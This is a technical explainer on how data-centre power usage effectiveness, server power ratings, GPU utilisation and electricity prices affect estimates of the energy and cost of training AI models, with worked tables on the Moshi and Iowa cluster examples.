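The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as the total energy a data centre uses over 12 continuous months divided by the energy its computing equipment uses in that period. At a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses 0.2 kWh on overhead for every kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses.

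The standard divides the equipment as follows:

| Computing equipment | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Servers, storage and network equipment | Cooling plant outside the racks |
| Fans, pumps and controllers inside racks | Transformers, switchgear and backup power systems |
| Power distribution inside racks | Lighting, lifts, security and fire protection |
| Workstations for managing the servers | Computers that only run the building |

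The total normally comes from the utility meter. For the computing energy, ISO/IEC allows three metering points, and the choice affects the result because some power is lost between them. In this illustrative example, a site takes 12,000 MWh from the grid in a year:

| Where the operator meters computing energy | Reading | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the backup power system | 10,500 MWh | 1.14 |
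| Output of the distribution units | 10,300 MWh | 1.17 |
| Input of the computing equipment | 10,000 MWh | 1.20 |

Server power estimates usually measure power drawn at the server's plug, so the third PUE is the right one to use. Multiplying the servers' 10,000 MWh by 1.14 would make the total 5% too low. The standard recommends one of the two more precise metering points for any site that reports a PUE of 1.15 or less. AWS meters at the middle point, according to its *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024).

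An estimate can miss the conversion losses in a rack's power shelves. The standard appears to count these shelves as computing equipment, so PUE would not cover their losses. If the server's power rating also excludes them, as the 24-kilowatt rating for NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8 may, the estimator has to add them separately.

PUE can also include electricity that the site never buys. If a data centre buys chilled water from a district cooling company, the standard adds the electricity used to produce and deliver that cooling. When the supplier's figure is unknown, the operator must assume 0.4 kWh of electricity for each kilowatt-hour of heat removed. At a site that removes all its heat this way, this assumption adds about 0.4 to the PUE. The supplier in the standard's example uses half that amount of electricity per kilowatt-hour of heat.

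### Current values

Published PUEs differ partly because they cover different groups of data centres. For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators for the annual average at their own site and received 644 answers. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) recalculates the industry average with more weight on larger sites. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* and AWS give company-wide averages. For specialised AI facilities, Epoch AI cites an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024).

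The last column applies each value to the earlier worked case, in which the computing equipment used 748 MWh.

| Figure | PUE | Overhead in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Google, company average over 12 months | 1.09 | 67 MWh |
| AWS, company average for 2025 | 1.14 | 105 MWh |
| Specialised AI facilities, US, 2023 | 1.14 | 105 MWh |
| Scaleway, the cloud company that hosted Kyutai's cluster | 1.25 | 187 MWh |
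| Uptime Institute, weighted by capacity | 1.36 | 269 MWh |
| Epoch AI, large AI sites at peak | 1.4 | 299 MWh |
| All US data centres, 2023 | 1.43 | 322 MWh |
| Donnellan and colleagues, every site counted equally | 1.52 | 389 MWh |

The two Uptime averages show how much weighting matters. Suppose nine old sites each use 2 megawatts for computing at a PUE of 1.6, and one new site uses 100 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2. The average per site is 1.56, but weighted by computing power it is 1.26. A large training run is much more likely to take place at the new site.

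Weighting also affects Google's claim that its data centres use about 84% less overhead energy than the industry average for the same computing. That comparison uses an industry average PUE of 1.56, which is in line with Uptime's earlier per-site figures, but Google has described its own average as weighted by energy. The saving is 75% when measured against the capacity-weighted industry average of 1.36.

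Older buildings keep the survey average high. More than a quarter of respondents work in data centres over 15 years old, where major changes to the cooling can be expensive or disruptive. But 23% work at sites with a PUE below 1.3. New sites often reach that level in climates where they can cool with outside air or by evaporating water. Evaporation saves electricity but uses water, which PUE doesn't measure.

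Efficiency also depends on control over the hardware. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), an analysis funded by AWS, notes that a company running its own servers in its own buildings can design the two together, whereas a landlord with many tenants has to cool whatever equipment they bring. This helps explain why Google and AWS report lower values than most of the industry. Wu and Brocklehurst (2025) caution in *Total Energy Model 4.0* that efficient data centres may be more likely to report, so the public figures may make the industry as a whole look more efficient than it is.

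The PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities probably comes from modelling, so its match with the AWS average is not independent confirmation. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's update to its 2024 report, bases its PUE values on simulations of cooling systems and otherwise keeps the earlier method.

Epoch AI extends its PUE estimate for AI facilities to other years by subtracting 0.29, the gap in 2023, from the laboratory's average PUE for all data centres. This method can't work indefinitely, because if the overall average fell to 1.29, AI facilities would have a PUE of 1, with no energy used for cooling or lost in power delivery. Assuming instead that AI facilities' overhead stays at about a third of the average, as in 2023, would avoid this problem.

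### One site and one season

A company's average power usage effectiveness (PUE) can be a poor guide to the PUE of the site where a model was trained. AWS averaged 1.14 worldwide in 2025, but its London data centres averaged 1.23, according to AWS's *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026). The twelve-month figures in Google's 2026 table range from 1.04 in Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.15 in Storey County, Nevada.

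New sites tend to have a higher PUE at first. Google's London and Mesa, Arizona, campuses, which don't yet have twelve months of data, had PUEs of 1.26 and 1.22 in the latest quarter. The PUE of the company's second Singapore facility fell from 1.23 in early 2022 to 1.14 in the latest table. AI developers often put new clusters in new buildings, so the first training runs there may have more overhead than the operator's average.

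Weather also matters for runs shorter than a year. At Storey County, PUE was 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.15 over the preceding twelve months. For a run there that quarter, using the annual figure would understate the overhead by about a third and the total by 6%. The standard's term for a PUE measured over less than a year is "interim PUE".

A data centre's designed PUE is a target, not a measurement. The 1.08 that Thomassen used for the Barcelona supercomputer is a designed PUE, so the real value may be higher.

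When the site is unknown, a PUE of 1.1 to 1.25 covers most of the evidence on data centres likely to host a large training run. The lower half of that range suits the largest cloud companies' established sites.

### Peak and average

Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.4 is for a data centre at maximum load. Using it to estimate energy use at a site whose factor averages 1.14 over the year would make the total 23% too high.

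The 1.4 is uncertain. Epoch AI averaged two figures, 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for AI data centres and 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for sites above 30 megawatts. But Uptime's survey collects annual averages, so the 1.44 may not be a peak figure. Heavy computing by itself usually lowers PUE, because it spreads the fixed overhead over more computing. A high PUE at peak load would come mainly from hot weather, when the cooling plant has to work hardest.

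Epoch AI's formula for the peak demand of GPU clusters multiplies the chips' rated power by an annual average PUE, so it probably allows too little for cooling on the hottest days.

The size of a grid connection is an even less reliable basis for estimating energy use. Smith and colleagues estimate that sites use around 50% of their connection's capacity on average, because operators need spare capacity for backup and maintenance. A site with a 100-megawatt connection would then use about 438 GWh a year, compared with 876 GWh at full capacity.

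### How liquid cooling can raise PUE

Fans inside servers count as computing equipment, although their only job is cooling. If an operator replaces them with liquid cooling, the computing energy falls. PUE then rises unless the building's overhead falls by at least the same percentage.

The figures below are illustrative. Both servers do the same work, and the building's overhead stays the same.

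| Power per server | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronics | 6.8 kW | 6.8 kW |
| Fans and pumps inside the rack | 1.2 kW | 0.2 kW |
| **Computing equipment** | **8.0 kW** | **7.0 kW** |
| Cooling plant and power losses | 1.6 kW | 1.6 kW |
| **Total** | **9.6 kW** | **8.6 kW** |
| **PUE** | **1.20** | **1.23** |

If the building's overhead stays at 1.6 kilowatts, the liquid-cooled server uses 10% less electricity in total but has a worse PUE. In practice the overhead would probably fall too, since there is less heat to remove, but it would have to fall by 12.5%, to 1.4 kilowatts, to keep the PUE at 1.20.

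An estimate therefore needs a server power figure and a PUE for the same kind of cooling. Multiplying the liquid-cooled server's 7.0 kilowatts by the air-cooled building's PUE of 1.20 gives 8.4 kilowatts, which is too low for either system. It is 12.5% too low for the air-cooled system, because neither number includes the server fans. This mistake would be easy to make with the MLPerf readings, which came from servers immersed in liquid.

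Liquid cooling can also change how the chips run. Newkirk and colleagues point out that cooler GPUs can sustain higher clock speeds, which may raise their power draw but shorten the job. Total energy use could therefore rise or fall, and PUE doesn't measure this effect.

Reusing waste heat can also worsen a data centre's PUE. If the site runs heat pumps to warm nearby homes, the pumps' electricity counts towards its total, but the heat delivered is not subtracted. ISO/IEC rules out using PUE to compare different data centres, because the ratio also depends on factors such as local weather, how heavily the computing equipment is used and how much backup equipment a site has.

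### Conversion losses counted twice

Newkirk and colleagues illustrate their formula for server power with a hypothetical cluster in Iowa. Its 2,500 servers hold 20,000 H100s and train a model for 90 days, with each server drawing a predicted 7.3 kilowatts. They assume a PUE of 1.1 and a further 10% for power conversion and switching losses in the facility, and calculate a total of 49 GWh. With the server's rated power of 10.2 kilowatts instead, the same method gives 68 GWh.

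The further 10% for conversion losses counts the same losses twice. The paper has already defined PUE as total facility electricity divided by the electricity that computing equipment draws at the plug, and it lists power distribution among the things PUE covers. The 10% is also incompatible with the assumed PUE, because losing a tenth of the site's electricity in conversion would make PUE at least 1.11 before any cooling.

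| Step | At 7.3 kW per server | At 10.2 kW per server |
|---|---|---|
| Computing energy (2,500 servers × 2,160 hours) | 39.4 GWh | 55.1 GWh |
| With PUE of 1.1 | 43.4 GWh | 60.6 GWh |
| With PUE of 1.1 and another factor of 1.1 | 47.7 GWh | 66.6 GWh |
| Published | 49 GWh | 68 GWh |

The published totals are slightly higher than multiplying by 1.1 twice would give. Dividing by 0.9 twice gives 48.7 and 68.0 GWh, so the team probably treated each 10% as a share of the facility's total. A PUE of 1.1 means that overhead is 10% of computing energy, or 9.1% of the total. Similarly, Google's PUE of 1.09 is consistent with its finding that overhead took 8% of the energy for a Gemini prompt, because 0.09 is about 8% of 1.09.

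Without the extra 10%, the cluster uses about 43 GWh, and the published figure is 13% too high. At the paper's carbon intensity for Iowa's grid, the difference comes to about 2,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The paper's main comparison still holds, because the double counting affects both columns by the same proportion. The server rating still gives a result 40% higher than the formula, though the gap in energy shrinks from 19 GWh to about 17 GWh. Comparing the published 68 GWh with the corrected 43 GWh would exaggerate the effect of the rating, since part of that difference comes from the conversion losses.

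Another error happens to offset the first. As the previous section noted, the calculation leaves out storage, management servers and a third tier of network switches, which would add roughly 10%. Including them and counting the conversion losses once gives 47.7 GWh, within 3% of the published result.

### When overhead does not follow the load

Because PUE multiplies the computing energy, an error in that energy causes the same percentage error in the total, which a more accurate PUE can't correct. In the Iowa example, an error of 1 kilowatt per server changes the estimate of computing energy by 5.4 GWh and the estimate of the facility's total by 5.9 GWh.

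The multiplication assumes that overhead rises and falls in proportion to computing. In reality, some of it is constant. Lights stay on, transformers lose some power whenever they are connected, and pumps and fans may have a minimum speed. Suppose a site designed for 10 megawatts of computing has a constant overhead of 1 megawatt, plus 0.1 megawatts for each megawatt of computing:

| Computing load | Overhead | Total | PUE |
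|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.0 MW | 12.0 MW | 1.20 |
| 5 MW | 1.5 MW | 6.5 MW | 1.30 |
| 2 MW | 1.2 MW | 3.2 MW | 1.60 |

At half load, applying the full-load PUE of 1.20 would give an estimate of 6 megawatts, 8% below the true total. The error could be much larger for a cluster that fills only part of a new building.

Google's early records include a data centre that had a high PUE in the third quarter of 2008 because it held little working equipment and engineers were still testing the building. During such tests, they sometimes ran all the chillers and fans at once. PUE improved at two other sites the following year as their computing load grew and they made better use of the cooling plant.

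A constant overhead also means that wasting electricity can improve a site's PUE. If the site in the table has busy servers drawing 5 megawatts and leaves on idle servers drawing another megawatt, its PUE falls from 1.30 to 1.27, but its total demand rises by 1.1 megawatts.

When several jobs share a site, the estimator has to decide how to allocate the constant part of the overhead. Adding a 1-megawatt training job to the example site raises its demand by 1.1 megawatts, because the lights and transformers were already on. Multiplying by the site's PUE instead gives the job a share of that existing overhead, for a total of 1.2 megawatts at full load. The smaller figure measures the electricity the job added, but the larger one is better for a footprint because the footprints of all the jobs then add up to what the site used.

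## How much each assumption changes the total

López-Rauhut and colleagues' estimate for Moshi, Kyutai's speech model, uses every kind of factor described so far, and they list all of its inputs. Anyone can therefore recalculate their total of 5.23 GWh, changing one input at a time to see its effect. A tenfold error in CPU utilisation changes the total by only 3%, but halving the power assumed for fans, network cards and other parts lowers it by 20%.

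### The calculation line by line

Kyutai logged 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 407,500 server-hours at eight GPUs per server. Multiplying the server-hours by each part's power gives the energy figures in the table.

| Step | Power per server | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs at 95% of 700 W | 5,320 W | 2,168 MWh |
| Two CPUs at 5% of 350 W | 35 W | 14 MWh |
| Memory | 126 W | 51 MWh |
| Fans, network cards and other parts | 3,774 W | 1,538 MWh |
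| **Whole server** | **9,255 W** | **3,771 MWh** |
| × 1.11 for switches, storage and management | 10,273 W | 4,186 MWh |
| × 1.25 for PUE | 12,841 W | 5,233 MWh |

The last line works out to 1.6 kilowatts per GPU, or 2.3 times the chip's rated power. The 1,000 GPUs in the earlier example used 1.25 kilowatts each because overheads were lower at every level.

López-Rauhut and colleagues write the last two steps as an addition. They calculate overhead as (PUE − 1) × cluster factor + (cluster factor − 1), which comes to 0.3875 times the servers' energy. Adding the servers' own energy gives 1.3875, the same as 1.11 × 1.25. PUE has to apply to the switches and storage because they also need cooling. Adding 11% and 25% separately to the servers' energy would give 1.36, making the total 2% too low.

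The sum of the parts depends heavily on the server's rated maximum, because the 3,774 watts are that maximum minus the GPUs, CPUs and memory. Those parts therefore enter the calculation twice, with opposite signs, and most of their power cancels out:

**10,200 − 280 − 665 = 9,255 watts**

The estimate treats 5% of GPU power (280 watts) and 95% of CPU power (665 watts) as unused. Although the calculation starts from individual parts, its result equals the server's rating minus 9%.

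The GPU's own rating therefore hardly affects the total here. If NVIDIA had rated the chip at 770 watts instead of 700, the GPU line would rise by 532 watts while the remainder would fall by 560, so the server's total would drop by 28 watts, or 0.3%. But raising the server's rating by 10% would raise the total by 11%.

### Two inputs the researchers tested

López-Rauhut and colleagues use their 95% "GPU utilisation" as a power fraction. They chose 95% because Kyutai had observed near-full utilisation during most runs, with brief periods of lighter work. Those observations may show only how busy the GPUs were, not how much power they drew.

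The researchers acknowledge that 95% utilisation may be too high for early experiments and debugging. They recalculated the total for utilisations from 50% to 100% and for three values of PUE. The results are in GWh, with the change from the published total in brackets.

| GPU utilisation | PUE 1.10 | PUE 1.25 | PUE 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.35 (−36%) | 3.81 (−27%) | 4.26 (−18%) |
| 60% | 3.63 (−31%) | 4.12 (−21%) | 4.62 (−12%) |
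| 70% | 3.91 (−25%) | 4.44 (−15%) | 4.97 (−5%) |
| 80% | 4.19 (−20%) | 4.76 (−9%) | 5.33 (+2%) |
| 95% | 4.60 (−12%) | 5.23 | 5.86 (+12%) |
| 100% | 4.74 (−9%) | 5.39 (+3%) | 6.04 (+15%) |

As in the emissions estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, errors can offset one another. At a utilisation of 80% and a PUE of 1.40, the result is within 2% of the published figure, although either change alone moves the result by about 10%.

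López-Rauhut and colleagues describe 50% as an extreme scenario, and the arithmetic supports them. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of Moshi's compute. If the GPUs averaged 50% during that work and 95% during the rest, the overall average would be 89% and the total would fall by only 4%. The average would fall to 70% only if the GPUs ran at 50% for more than half of all GPU-hours.

A more likely value comes from Olmo 3, whose GPUs averaged about 83% of their rated power during development. At 83%, Moshi's total would be 4.85 GWh, 7% lower than published.

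### The assumptions in order of effect

The next table adds several inputs that López-Rauhut and colleagues left fixed. Each row changes one thing and keeps everything else as published.

| Change | New total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation of 50% | 3.81 GWh | −27% |
| Half the power for fans, network cards and other parts | 4.17 GWh | −20% |
| Metered 7.79 kW per server in place of the sum | 4.40 GWh | −16% |
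| GPU utilisation of 70% | 4.44 GWh | −15% |
| PUE of 1.10 or 1.40 | 4.60 or 5.86 GWh | −12% or +12% |
| Server rating of 11.3 kW, from NVIDIA's heat figure | 5.86 GWh | +12% |
| GPU-hours 10% lower or higher | 4.71 or 5.76 GWh | −10% or +10% |
| No cluster overhead | 4.71 GWh | −10% |
| GPU utilisation of 83% | 4.85 GWh | −7% |
| CPU utilisation of 50% | 5.41 GWh | +3% |
| Memory power doubled | 5.30 GWh | +1.4% |

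The ranking depends partly on how much each row varies its input. GPU-hours rank fairly low only because Kyutai kept good logs, so 10% is a reasonable error to test. For a model whose developer published nothing, GPU-hours would rank first by a wide margin.

The memory row keeps the 3,774 watts fixed, since repeating the subtraction would cancel the change.

The metered row replaces the whole sum with the average power that Newkirk and colleagues give for Brookhaven's server while it trained a language model. If Kyutai's servers also averaged 7,790 watts and their GPUs really drew 5,320, the other parts drew 2,470 watts, compared with 3,935 in the published sum. Most of the 16% difference would then come from overestimating the power of those parts.

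Combining this row with a lower GPU utilisation would count part of the same correction twice, because the metered figure already reflects the lower power draw of lightly loaded GPUs.

Brookhaven's power readings varied during the run, with a standard deviation of 0.61 kilowatts, but the average over the eight hours is known much more precisely. The larger uncertainty is whether Kyutai's servers and jobs resembled Brookhaven's. Average power ranged from 5.91 to 7.79 kilowatts per server across the five language-model jobs that Newkirk and colleagues analysed. Using those figures would put Moshi's total 16 to 36% below the published one. The lowest figure comes from a job that lasted about two minutes, so it is a poor guide to a nine-month project.

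When Latif and colleagues loaded the GPUs and CPUs in Brookhaven's server as heavily as they could, the server drew a median of 8.43 kilowatts. Even at that power, Moshi would have used 4.77 GWh, 9% less than the estimate. Servers with more network hardware have peaked at about 10 kilowatts, but the estimate assumes that Moshi's servers averaged 9.255 kilowatts over the whole project.

### Why some errors shrink and others do not

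An error in a factor that multiplies everything, such as GPU-hours, passes into the total in full. An error in one part of a sum passes on only that part's share:

**change in total = share of the sum × change in the part**

GPUs make up 57.5% of server power, so lowering their utilisation from 95% to 50%, which cuts GPU power by 47.4%, reduces server power by 27%. Raising CPU utilisation from 5% to 50% multiplies CPU power by ten, but server power rises by 3% because CPUs start at 0.4% of it.

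The next table makes the inputs comparable by raising each one by a tenth.

| Input raised by a tenth | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Server's rated maximum | +11% |
| GPU-hours | +10% |
| Average GPU power | +5.7% |
| Power of fans, network cards and other parts | +4.1% |
| Overhead of the building (0.25 to 0.275) | +2.0% |
| Overhead of the cluster (0.11 to 0.121) | +1.0% |
| Memory power | +0.14% |
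| CPU utilisation | +0.04% |

The two overhead rows are small, even though PUE and the cluster factor multiply everything, because each factor is 1 plus an overhead and only the overhead is in doubt. PUE can't be below 1, since a data centre can't use less electricity than its own computing equipment. If the correct PUE is 1.25, misjudging the building's overhead by half would give 1.125 or 1.375, making both PUE and the total 10% too low or too high.

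Applying utilisation inside the sum rather than outside it changes the total a great deal. López-Rauhut and colleagues apply it to the GPUs alone, whereas the product form, with its fixed server overhead factor, in effect applies it to the whole server.

| GPU utilisation | Applied to the GPUs only | Applied to the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −27% | −47% |
| 60% | −21% | −37% |
| 70% | −15% | −26% |
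| 80% | −9% | −16% |
| 100% | +3% | +5% |

At 50%, the two methods give 3.81 and 2.75 GWh for the same servers and the same hours.

The true figure is probably between the two. At Brookhaven, the non-GPU parts drew about twice as much power when the GPUs were fully loaded as when they were idle, so about half of the parts' full-load power seems to be constant. If the other half scaled with GPU power, the 50% case would lower Moshi's total by 37%.

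*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) multiplies chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the ratio of average to rated power, and PUE. It uses a ratio of 75% for GPUs and 43% for Google's own AI chips, and a PUE of 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else. For Moshi, these inputs give an average of 7.65 kilowatts per server (10.2 kilowatts × 0.75) and a total of 3.90 GWh.

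The result is 26% below the published estimate, partly because the method has no factor for switches and storage outside the servers. Including a factor of 1.11 for this equipment raises the result to 4.33 GWh, close to the 4.40 GWh based on the metered server.

The formula in the main text of *The Rising Costs* uses "Hardware TDP", but only the appendix explains that Cottier and colleagues first scale the chip's rating up to a whole server. A reader who entered the H100's 700 watts without this adjustment would get 2.14 GWh, 59% below the published figure.

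By coincidence, multiplying GPU power by overhead factors can also give nearly the same total as a sum. Moshi's sum is equivalent to multiplying GPU power by 2.41 (1.74 × 1.11 × 1.25), while Epoch AI uses 2.44 for GB200 sites. Using 2.44 with Moshi's GPU power would give 5.29 GWh, only 1% above the published total. The two multipliers describe different hardware, and Epoch AI's applies to peak operation. They are close because Epoch AI's lower server factor and higher building factor happen to offset each other.

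The rule about shares also applies to the step from electricity to emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues put Moshi's carbon footprint at 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 105 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware. With GPU utilisation at 50%, the electricity falls by 27% but the footprint falls by only 18%, because the manufacturing emissions stay the same. France's low-carbon grid makes this difference unusually large. On Poland's grid, the electricity alone would cause about 3,200 tonnes, and the same change in utilisation would reduce the footprint by 26%.

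### Combining the uncertainties

The range for the total has to allow for several inputs being wrong at once. The published inputs are a poor starting point for that range because the GPUs could easily average less than 95% of their rating but not much more, and the 3,774 watts include the manufacturer's design margin.

The next table starts instead from middle values that fit the measurements in earlier sections. The ranges around them are judgements about what is plausible for Moshi, not formal probability estimates. The 5% for GPU-hours allows for errors in the logs and for the extra servers that Kyutai rented but López-Rauhut and colleagues left out.

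| Input | Low | Middle | High | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 3.10 million | 3.26 million | 3.42 million | ±5.0% |
| GPUs in one server | 4,480 W | 5,040 W | 5,600 W | ±6.8% |
| Rest of the server | 2,400 W | 3,200 W | 4,000 W | ±9.7% |
| Cluster overhead factor | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.14 | ±2.7% |
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.35 | ±8.0% |

The middle values give 8,240 watts per server and a total of 4.66 GWh, 11% below the published estimate.

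If the errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, and they will partly cancel. The usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

**√(5.0² + 6.8² + 9.7² + 2.7² + 8.0²) ≈ 15%**

This gives a range of 3.94 to 5.38 GWh, which includes the published figure. Because the errors are squared, the largest ones account for most of the range's width. Knowing the cluster factor exactly would leave the range almost unchanged at ±15%, while knowing the power of the rest of the server would narrow it to ±12%.

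If every input is at the high end of its range, the factors multiply to 1.05 × 1.165 × 1.027 × 1.08, or 1.36. The total is then 6.32 GWh, 36% above the middle estimate. If every input is at the low end, the total is 3.31 GWh, 29% below the middle estimate.

The errors in this kind of estimate are probably not independent, because many share a cause. Relying on manufacturers' ratings tends to overstate the power of every part whose rating is a maximum. Busy GPUs also produce more heat, which makes the server's fans work harder, and hot weather can raise both fan power and PUE. The published Moshi estimate probably overstates GPU utilisation, the power of the other parts, and the power of the switches, for which it uses peak ratings.

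A correlation coefficient *r* describes how closely two errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. For two errors *a* and *b*, the combined error is:

**√(a² + b² + 2rab)**

The errors for the GPUs (6.8%) and the rest of the server (9.7%) combine to 12% if their correlation *r* is 0, 14% if it is 0.5 and 16.5% if it is 1. If every pair of inputs in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the combined error would be 25% and the range would be about 3.5 to 5.8 GWh. Nobody has measured these correlations, but an error of 25% is easier to defend than one of 15%.

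Cottier and colleagues combine their uncertainties by simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, draw random values many times, calculate the cost for each draw and report the range containing the middle 90% of results. They use a log-normal distribution for most inputs, in which half the typical value is as likely as double. This suits estimates that might be wrong by a multiple rather than by a few percent.

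GPU-hours are often the main source of uncertainty in the total. Cottier and colleagues treat training chip-hours as accurate only to within a factor of three, because developers seldom publish them. An estimator can combine such factors in the same way as percentages by first taking their logarithms. If Moshi's hours were that uncertain and the other inputs had the ranges in the table, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 3.03, hardly more than the factor of 3 from the hours alone, so better figures for PUE or fan power would barely narrow the range.

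The gap between a final run and a whole project can be larger still. Cottier and colleagues multiply the final run's compute by 1.2 to 4 to estimate the compute for developing a model. Moshi's final runs took fewer than about 130,000 GPU-hours, so even the highest multiplier would give no more than about 520,000, but the whole project used more than six times that many.

### What the difference costs

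US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kWh in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Kyutai trained Moshi earlier and in Paris, so the costs below illustrate the size of the uncertainty, not what Kyutai actually paid.

| Estimate | Energy | Cost at 9.64 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
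| Published | 5.23 GWh | $504,000 |
| GPU utilisation of 50% | 3.81 GWh | $367,000 |
| Metered server power | 4.40 GWh | $425,000 |
| Middle values | 4.66 GWh | $449,000 |
| Independent errors | 3.94–5.38 GWh | $380,000–$518,000 |
| All inputs low or all high | 3.31–6.32 GWh | $319,000–$609,000 |

Replacing the published server power with the metered figure lowers the estimated bill by about $80,000. The difference grows in proportion to the size of the run. In the hypothetical Iowa cluster of 20,000 H100s, using the server's rated power instead of the formula by Newkirk and colleagues adds about 17 GWh, or $1.7 million, to the estimate over 90 days.

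The choice of price can matter more than any assumption about power. EIA also lists a commercial price of 14.47 cents, at which Moshi's published energy would cost $757,000, or 50% more. Both EIA prices are averages, which the agency calculates by dividing utilities' revenue by their sales, and a large data centre may negotiate a different rate. Epoch AI's cost model uses 8.34 cents, an average of states' 2024 industrial prices weighted by the number of data-centre projects in each state. At that price, the bill would be $436,000.

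European prices vary even more. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in Europe* (2026) reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, for the second half of 2025. At the EU average for businesses of €18.37 per 100 kWh, Moshi's electricity would cost €961,000. The same energy would cost €391,000 in Finland, which had the lowest price (€7.48), and €1.34 million in Ireland, which had the highest (€25.52). The highest price is 3.4 times the lowest, while the highest energy total in the table is only 1.9 times the lowest.

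These prices apply to businesses that use 500 to 2,000 MWh a year. By the published estimate, Moshi's 127-server cluster would use about 14,000 MWh a year if it were always busy, and customers that use that much usually pay less per kilowatt-hour.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a model. Cottier and colleagues studied the final training runs of 41 models that were among the largest of their time, up to the end of 2023. Energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, with hardware counted as the value the equipment lost during the run. When they added the cost of experiments and research staff for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, energy made up 2 to 6% of the total.

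Electricity is a similar share of the total in a newer calculation by Epoch AI, which models the yearly cost, including buildings, servers and labour, of an American data centre with GB200 systems and 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. The equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, with a PUE of 1.14, so the site uses about 7,090 GWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity costs $591 million, or 7% of the $8.5 billion total. EIA's August 2026 price would raise the share to about 8%.

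If energy makes up 7% of the total cost, overestimating it by 16% makes the total only about 1% too high. Refining the power figures therefore does little to improve an estimate of what a model cost to train. The expected life of the equipment has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's yearly total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven, whereas doubling the price of electricity would add roughly $0.6 billion.

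Developers may struggle to get enough power even though electricity is a small share of the cost. Cottier and colleagues caution that regulation and logistics may limit the supply to large clusters. A site without a big enough grid connection can't run all its GPUs.
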